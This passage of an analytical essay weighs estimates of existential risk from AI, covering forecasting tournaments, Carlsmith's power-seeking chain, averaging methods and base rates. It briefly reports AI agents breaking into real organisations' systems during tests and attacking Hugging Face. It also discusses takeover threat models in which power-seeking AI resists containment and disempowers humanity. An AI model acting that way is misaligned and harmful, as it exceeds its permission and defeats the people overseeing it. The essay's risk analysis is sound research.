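FRI had hoped to learn from these scores whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on existential risk were all close to zero. This undermines the argument that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they are better forecasters. It doesn't support the experts' view either, although they predicted AI progress somewhat more accurately.

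Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower risks. The median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may have little to do with the future of AI.

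Two results suggest that the superforecasters would not have given a much higher extinction risk if they had known how fast AI would improve. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%; the same respondents had earlier put AI extinction at 0.225%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters, and Alexander reports that most of them kept their old views. Neither result is conclusive, since AGI arriving around 2030 would leave less time to prepare than AGI arriving in 2070.

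A reader with no reason to prefer either group could weight their medians equally, which gives about a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. No weighted average of the two can exceed 3%. Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, felt some pressure to defer but came down only to 20–25%, partly because McCluskey's account of the debate hadn't impressed him. He has a point about the quality of the arguments, but the tournament gave no special reason to trust the people with high estimates either.

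### One in fifty or one in thirty million

All of these numbers depend on people being able to turn a degree of belief into a probability. In the experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, FRI tested this on 912 college graduates who weren't in the tournament, first asking them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X".

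| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. FRI changed both the format and the examples at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily people's true beliefs. An estimate of 1 in 30 million makes AI extinction three times less likely than a given newborn becoming president, and few people could have good grounds for such confidence. Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and chose a number that looked small on the scale in front of them, such as 2% on a scale of percentages, or one in several million after examples about lightning and presidents.

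Tournament participants may be less easily swayed. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still matter. If the experts' answers shifted only a hundredfold, 3% would become 0.03%. The background material for participants also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled answers towards that number. Such a list doesn't determine the answer, though, since the superforecasters had the same material and still ended at 0.38%.

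The experiment suggests that someone who simply feels that the risk is about 10% can check that number by comparing it with coin flips. An event with a 10% chance is slightly less likely than getting three heads in a row with a fair coin. If that seems far too likely for the end of humanity, the person probably meant "unlikely but possible" by "10%", and it would be a mistake to use the number in a calculation that gives different answers for 10% and 0.1%.

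Estimates of AI's share of extinction risk seem more consistent than estimates of the risk itself. Dividing the median estimate for AI by the median for all causes gives only a rough share, but AI accounts for 40% of the graduates' extinction risk when they answer in percentages and 50% when they answer in odds. In the tournament, its share was 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, even the superforecasters gave AI the largest part. These forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding which danger to work on than for judging how large the danger is.

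### The 10% in the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated, for two scenarios, the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

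| Median expert: AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in this table applies only if progress is rapid. Suppose, for illustration, that progress could only be slow or rapid, with a 25% chance of rapid. The overall risk by 2100 would then be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With even odds it would be 6%, and it would reach 10% only if rapid progress were certain.

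The risk is also spread over many decades. In the rapid case, a 5% risk by 2050 averages about 0.2% a year, a fifth of the annual rate implied by Hubinger's extinction estimate.

Optimistic and pessimistic participants agreed that faster AI progress raises the danger because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to force governments to act first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters' doubts about extinction don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

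The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, which the median expert put at 15% by 2100 in the rapid case. FRI divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes to get AI's share of the total risk. The median expert's share was 67% in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow case. Some participants who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a war or an engineered epidemic might count towards AI's share even if AI only contributed to it.

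A catastrophe on this scale could still fall short of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. If the 2022 experts' ratio also applied to the 2026 experts, their 10% in the rapid case would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction. The total for existential catastrophe could be higher, because FRI's question leaves out any permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

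## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Some researchers split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Readers who disagree with the result can see which step they dispute, which they can't do when a forecaster on a panel gives only a total. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the risk that humans permanently lose control, whether or not most people survive. FRI's 2026 question leaves out that outcome. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, FRI's funder.

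### Six claims about the years to 2070

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, have an accurate picture of what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith expects many such systems to have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. An AI system with the wrong goal might try to stop people from containing the harm it causes, unlike a damaged nuclear plant, which can spread contamination but doesn't resist the clean-up.

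The argument has six claims, and each probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. The last column shows which way evidence from 2025 and 2026 moves each probability.

| Claim, by 2070 | Probability (2021) | Product so far | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Up |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Up |
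| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Slightly up |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Both ways |
| 5. Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Both ways |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Almost none |

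Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. Raising only steps 3 and 5, from 40% to 57% each, would double the total. He calls his numbers unstable. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

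The deadline matters here too. A 10% risk spread evenly from 2022 to 2070 is about 0.22% a year, a fifth of the rate that Hubinger's estimate implies.

### The evidence since 2025

Progress in AI raises the first probability. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that recursive self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Carlsmith doubted step 2 mainly because specialised tools might do most jobs without making plans of their own, which now looks less likely. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from summer 2026, describes a huge increase since mid-2025 in the quality and uses of AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

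If steps 1 and 2 were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's 2021 figures would give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Someone who accepted his whole argument in 2021 could therefore reach about 10% today because of AI's rapid progress alone. They should probably also raise the probability of step 3, because Carlsmith allowed for up to fifty years of safety research when he chose 40%.

Recent accidents also bear on step 3. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a dangerous system. Testing has revealed problems but also caused some. Anthropic has said that its models accessed the systems of three real organisations during tests, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task isn't necessarily seeking lasting power over people, so these cases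 raise the probability of step 3 only a little.

The same accidents may make steps 4 and 5 less likely. Carlsmith gave step 4 a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expected "warning shots", harmful but limited failures that would push companies and governments to act. The forum post's author thinks this has begun to happen and is now more optimistic that people could identify a rogue system and stop it, but still puts the chance of that at only 30%. Faster progress has the opposite effect. Carlsmith and FRI's 2026 panel both warn that it leaves people less time to adapt.

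Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. This is reassuring about the next year or two, but Carlsmith's fifth claim covers any system people might build before 2070.

Step 6 is mostly a moral judgment. Someone might doubt it because they believe that very intelligent systems will also be good, and so will use their power well. AI systems have done things they admit are wrong, such as breaking into databases, and the forum post treats this as weak evidence against that belief. But Carlsmith already put this step at 95%, so the evidence can't raise the estimate much.

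### Correlated steps

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal thinks Silver most likely erred by overlooking the correlation between stages. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown a strength that will probably help in the later ones.

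An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a candidate in a six-stage contest is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is about half of 53%, or 27%.

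Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct answer, 27%, if each one is conditional on passing the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is then 82%. Carlsmith's figures are also conditional, so correlation alone doesn't make his product wrong. But he admits that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier claims have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety research and government would both have failed badly. Someone making the estimate in 2021 may not have given this enough weight at step 5.

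### More steps and other routes

Most people hesitate to call any single claim 99% likely, so every extra step tends to lower the final estimate. No single number of steps is correct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument but adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Small errors also build up. If someone sets each of six probabilities at nine-tenths of its correct value, the product is only 53% of what it should be, and a 10% risk comes out as about 5%.

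Carlsmith tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test, because he was used to the longer version and wanted his numbers to agree. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem biases people towards low estimates, and cites a similar objection by Nate Soares. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could equally list what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe with Carlsmith's list,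 and the estimated chance of safety with the other.

The chain also leaves out some routes to disaster. A company might release a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive to use, or a system without all three of Carlsmith's properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. His figure also excludes disasters in which people use AI to seize power or destroy others, and AI failures that don't involve power-seeking. If his probabilities for the six steps are right, his figure is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from AI.

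Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed the report, gave step 3 a probability of 0.1% and arrived at a total risk of 0.00002%. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the same step 75%. His six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted arguments with many stages.

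### Bates's low-risk worlds

Thorstad and Kokotajlo each chose one number per step. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the uncertainty about each step matters at least as much as the best guess. He wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at about 15% if people invent AGI. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would substantially change its plans.

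Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. He assumed that AGI exists, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI system to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% of them gave a risk of at least 50%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who himself puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10, had used the same method to study why nobody has found alien civilisations.

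The results lean towards low risks because a high answer can't cancel out a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%. Even if the sixth answer is 100%, the highest possible, the product is still 1.3%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is an average of the simulated risks. He converted each risk to odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. He then took the geometric mean of the 5,000 odds, which is the 5,000th root of their product, and converted the result back into a probability.

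Carrying the uncertainty through the chain doesn't lower the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). When a computer picks the answer to each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from chance variation. That product was 18.7%, and Bates puts the ordinary average at "perhaps around 15%". So nearly all of the fall to 1.6% comes from his choice of a different kind of average.

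The simulations also mix answers from different people, so a simulated world may contain a combination of beliefs that nobody holds. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If people who think AI is hard to align also tend to think it is hard to contain, keeping each person's answers together would raise the average. Respondents' direct estimates of the total risk averaged 23.2%, which is consistent with such a correlation but doesn't prove it.

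Bates cares more about the spread of risks than about the 1.6%. He suggests that funders try to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and plan differently for each. This is sensible whichever average one prefers. A funder who learned that a rogue AI system would be easy to contain could save a lot of money on defences. But someone who has to act before finding out still needs a single probability.

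### One person with two models

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that either of two models of AI risk is right. On the first, the risk is 0.1%. On the second, it is 20%. The arithmetic mean is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%

The odds are about 0.001 on the first model and 0.25 on the second. Their geometric mean is about 0.0158, or a probability of about 1.6%. This matches Bates's headline figure by coincidence.

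The arithmetic mean is the right one here. Suppose there were 2,000 civilisations, half in the situation the first model describes and half in the second. About one of the first thousand and 200 of the second thousand would suffer a catastrophe, which is 201 out of 2,000, or 10.05%. If the probability were 1.6%, we would expect only 31.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. On the first model, the precaution saves 0.1 units on average, and on the second it saves 20. A person who can't tell which model is right should expect to save about 10, so the precaution is worth its cost. Someone who used 1.6% would expect to save less than 2 and would turn it down. In an expected-value choice like this one, a person weights each outcome by its probability, and the arithmetic mean gives the correct weight.

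Almost all of the 10% comes from the second, more pessimistic model. If the first model's risk were one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. If the person gave the second model a weight of a quarter, the arithmetic mean would fall to about 5%. They should therefore focus mainly on judging how likely the pessimistic model is to be right. Someone who can't justify a particular weight might prefer to state a range, known as an imprecise credence.

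### Several people with different forecasts

Combining other people's forecasts is a different problem, and statisticians and forecasters disagree about how to do it. If one person forecasts 0.1% and another 20%, each might have seen part of the evidence, or both might be making noisy guesses at the same number, so neither need have the right model. If their errors are about equally likely to multiply the odds by ten or divide them by ten, taking the geometric mean of their odds lets those errors cancel.

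Another advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether one averages before or after new evidence. If both people learn something that multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten, the mean rises tenfold in either case. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 53% and averaging afterwards gives 36%. This conflict disappears for one person with two models, because the same news makes the second model more credible and raises its weight from 50% to about 74%.

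A serious weakness of the geometric mean is that one forecaster who is certain there is no risk brings the group's figure to zero, however many others disagree. If the person combining the forecasts thinks that one forecaster is right and the other wrong, the forecasts are competing models again and should be combined using the arithmetic mean.

The choice between an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of the odds sometimes hardly matters. For the 2022 tournament's two medians for AI extinction, the arithmetic mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1%. The choice matters much more in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, which estimates a 42.22% risk from a chain of eleven claims. It then gives 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster, who put the risk that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.88%. A weighted arithmetic mean produces the 17.42% in the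 title, whereas a geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would give about 5%.

The author admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that a logarithmic adjustment was also possible. A year earlier, the same chain gave 37.5%, which the author reduced to a published figure of 3.38% to account for outside opinion and other doubts. The chain's result rose by less than five percentage points in a year, but the published figure rose fivefold, mostly because the author changed the corrections.

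## Rates for other catastrophes

Readers can also check a 10% estimate against the rates of other disasters. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions have base rates because geologists can count craters and deposits going back millions of years. There are no past extinctions from nuclear war, engineered disease or AI to count, so every figure for those hazards is a judgement.

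### Measured frequencies and judgements

The table lists measurements and judgements in separate columns. Most of the measurements appear in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). One column of judgements comes from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The other gives the median superforecaster's answers in the 2022 tournament, which Hadshar lists alongside Ord's.

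| Hazard | Measured: chance of the event per century | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 1 in 5,000 on average; 1 in 120,000 for the coming century | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Between 1 in 170 and 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Extinction from all natural causes | Almost certainly below 1 in 140; probably below 1 in 870 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
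| Nuclear war | No extinction to count | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Engineered pandemic | No extinction to count | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI | No extinction to count | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 |

The asteroid and volcano figures measure how often the events occur, and most such events would leave survivors. Impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. So even for volcanoes, an estimate of the probability of extinction depends partly on judgement.

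Kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, an average chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. That base rate would be the best estimate if we knew nothing more, but astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of these asteroids, which makes the estimate for the coming century 24 times lower.

Ord and the superforecasters disagree most about technologies that are still developing. Their estimates for nuclear war are nearly the same, but Ord's is 26 times theirs for AI and about 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord counts any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, not only extinction. That difference matters most for AI, but it can hardly explain a factor of 330 for pandemics.

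*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not completely objective and are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". He thinks each could easily be off by a factor of three, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. The essay raises the concern that readers will still anchor on his figures. titotal describes how this could produce a false consensus, in which a prominent thinker names a number, others settle near it, and newcomers take the agreement as evidence. Ord published his 1 in 10 estimate for AI in 2020, so it may have influenced later estimates of 10%.

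In the tournament, specialists in each hazard gave it a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median of 0.55% was about seven times the superforecasters'. In Williams's write-up of the results on biological risks, the median for natural and engineered diseases together was 1.01% among seven biorisk experts and 0.012% among the superforecasters.

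As with AI safety researchers, the specialists may be worried because of what they know, or they may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. Williams warns that the biorisk group was not representative. The two groups also gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. If the specialists had known of a specific danger, it should have shown up in those answers, unless they had in mind a route that nobody asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

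Nuclear war could kill many people without killing everyone. In Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster said 1%, and the median member of the US public said 10%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could hunt survivors down.

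### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Any list of natural hazards could leave some out, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from how long humans have lasted. They assume that natural causes have had a constant chance of ending the species. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

P = e^(−μt)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be roughly one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. The paper therefore treats rates above 1 in 14,000 as almost impossible and rates above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely.

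These are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the rate were that high, not the probabilities that the rate is that high. Someone with overwhelming independent reasons to believe in a high rate could still believe in it, but no such reasons are known, and a one-in-a-million result would outweigh most prior opinions.

An older starting point gives a lower upper limit on the extinction rate. If we count from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco, the rate is almost certainly below about 1 in 23,000 a year. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, it is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The genus is a doubtful basis for comparison, though, because *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* died out during that time, and only one species of the genus is left. Some fossil studies put the typical extinction rate for mammals as high as 1 in 560,000 a year, which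 is well below the limits based on modern humans but slightly above the one based on the genus.

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year, just below the lowest of these limits. His estimate excludes natural disease, which that limit includes and which he puts at a further 1 in 10,000 per century.

The bound also lets us check people's guesses, which is rarely possible. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts about 160 individual tournament forecasts of extinction from natural causes other than disease into yearly risks. The median was about 1 in 1.6 million, which passes every test above. But about one forecaster in twenty gave a risk of at least 1 in 7,800. At that rate, our species would have had about one chance in 160 billion of lasting 200,000 years. The tournament counted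 any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, so some of these forecasters may have been thinking of a collapse that humanity could recover from, while others probably guessed far too high.

titotal's imaginary friend Ed makes this mistake. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, so he gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would feel overconfident. The geological estimate is about 0.007%. Someone who says 10% for AI only because they don't feel entitled to say 1% may be making the same error, but nobody has a geological record to correct them with.

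### Only survivors can look back

Only a species that has survived can study its own fossils, so a long record of survival could be the result of luck. An upper limit on extinction risk estimated from that record could therefore be too low.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step, such as the development of language or science, that must happen before anyone can study the record. They consider only histories in which the step comes before extinction. If the step has a constant chance of happening each year, the almost-certain ceiling rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, however long the average wait.

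The correction is small because a species that developed science in a very dangerous world would probably have done so early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. In the rare cases where science comes first, it typically arrives after only about 1,000 years, since few species last longer. Scientists in such a world would therefore find that their species was young. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which is strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

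The argument fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Every species with scientists would then have survived at least that long, however dangerous its past, so our own survival would not be evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If extinction came once in 10,000 years on average, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^−20, or about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Rejecting the bound would require believing that science developing earlier was even less likely than that.

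They also point out that modern behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. Archaeologists have found art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago in parts of Africa, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Because the timing varied by more than 100,000 years, the process probably didn't follow a fixed schedule.

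### The short record of a new technology

This reasoning applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. A physicist in 1944 could not have used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, and the same limit applies to AI.

By this formula, the record of a new technology rules out little. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the risk of extinction had been 2.8% a year, they would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, so by the looser of the two standards their survival rules out only higher rates. By the same standard, the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only rates above about 44% a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, which would leave a 96% chance of surviving four years. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the systems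 he fears don't exist yet.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones, but the evidence is thin. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the almost certain upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction within a century is similarly claiming that AI is at least fourteen times as dangerous as all natural hazards together.

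More data would not necessarily help. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to human extinction gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause it in the next fifty years. But this extrapolation goes about ten million times beyond the deadliest attack on record, and a very slight bend in the curve would lower the estimate a thousandfold. The slope of the curve also changed over the period studied. There are far fewer deaths from AI to extrapolate from, and those involve today's systems.

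### Which past cases resemble AI

People can disagree about the reference class even for familiar hazards. Williams reports that tournament teams looked up how often an epidemic has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams found a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100, and most participants then forecast a lower chance because medicine has improved. For biological weapons, they couldn't agree on whether to count failed and suspected attacks. To choose a reference class for AI, they would first have to agree on what kind of thing AI is.

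*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates from several reference classes. Its fifty-year figures are for the effects of superhuman AI, so they don't account for whether anyone will build it.

Failed predictions of doom, which sceptics often start with, are a good reason not to believe a warning just because it is urgent or popular. Religious groups have announced the end of the world many times, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. This record suggests a probability near zero, but it could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Most prophecies also had no evidence behind them, so their failure tells us little about a warning backed by evidence.

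Freitas-Groff uses a more serious set of threats, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. His weighted average for the probability of extinction from one of these within fifty years is 0.005%. He notes that an AI system with its own goals could be more dangerous than an accident, which is the point the two sides dispute.

Another reference class is dangerous technologies that people have managed to live with, such as nuclear weapons. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but a short run of successes doesn't show that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from an assumption that carries as much weight as one past invention with half an extinction. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

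0.5 / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate, 0.61%, comes from a list of 81 threatening inventions. A list of seven gives 6.25%, close to his highest. If each invention had carried a 10% risk, humanity would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving all 81, but a 48% chance of surviving seven. Whether history contradicts a 10% risk therefore depends on how many past inventions someone counts as threatening, which Freitas-Groff admits is subjective.

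If Kennedy's odds were about right, some of this success was luck. People have also controlled dangerous technologies by using treaties, inspections and threats of retaliation to control whoever held them. This approach works for AI only as long as AI systems do what their holders want.

People who worry about AI more often compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, as the concerned forecasters in FRI's eight-week study did. Freitas-Groff's examples include the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The share of species lost ranges from zero to 67%, depending on the cases and adjustments. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, so the estimate again depends heavily on the choice of average.

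This comparison has weaknesses. Animals did not design humans, test them or decide when to release them. Most species have also survived humans so far, and some, such as rats, have done well. But survival is a low standard. Many wild animals now live or die according to what people do with their habitat, and if AI had the same power over humans, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

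Freitas-Groff therefore separately estimates how much of humanity's resources superhuman AI would come to control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. For extinction by 2070, his range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. He expects the figure for existential catastrophe to lie between the two sets of estimates. The 10% figure does, but this supports it only weakly, because the gap is wide and AI could control many resources without harming anyone.

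Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a new set of cases. Freitas-Groff replies that some sets are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. He is right that it is a useful starting point. But the choice between inventions and species depends on whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or more like a rival, and we can't settle that by counting past cases. Carlsmith tries to answer that question directly with his claims about power-seeking. Someone who starts from Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction and ends at 10% should be able to say which argument changed their estimate.

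### Ten years of ordinary risk

A life table shows the share of people at each age who would die before a later age if current death rates continued. The ordinary risks below are rounded from recent official tables for the United States. The next column adds a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade, treating the two risks as independent. At age 30, for example, the ordinary risk is 2%, so the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%.

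| Age now | Ordinary risk of death within ten years | With a 10% risk of extinction added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 2% | About 12% | Sixfold |
| 50 | About 6% | About 15% | Two and a half times |
| 70 | About 25% | About 33% | One and a third times |

If Hubinger's lower bound is right, AI is five times as likely to kill a 30-year-old American in the next decade as all other causes combined. For a 70-year-old, other causes are still much more likely to be fatal than AI. An American in their late fifties already has roughly a 10% chance of dying within ten years, and most people that age still make plans for their seventies.

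The ordinary risks are higher for men than for women, and lower in many other rich countries, where an extra 10% would be a larger relative increase for the young. Which AI estimate is used matters far more than these differences. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about 0.4% over ten years, which would raise the 30-year-old's risk only from 2% to 2.4%.

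## Whether an untestable probability can guide a choice

Some of the estimates so far differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody can test them. In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that governments shouldn't rely on them at all, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in September 2026, when p(doom) was in the headlines, adding "(still)" before "too unreliable" in the title. In a new preface, they write that the estimates have not become more rigorous since 2024.

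### No past cases, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should ask for evidence before believing an estimate of p(doom), as most people would if a forecaster announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They also think nobody can supply the evidence for p(doom).

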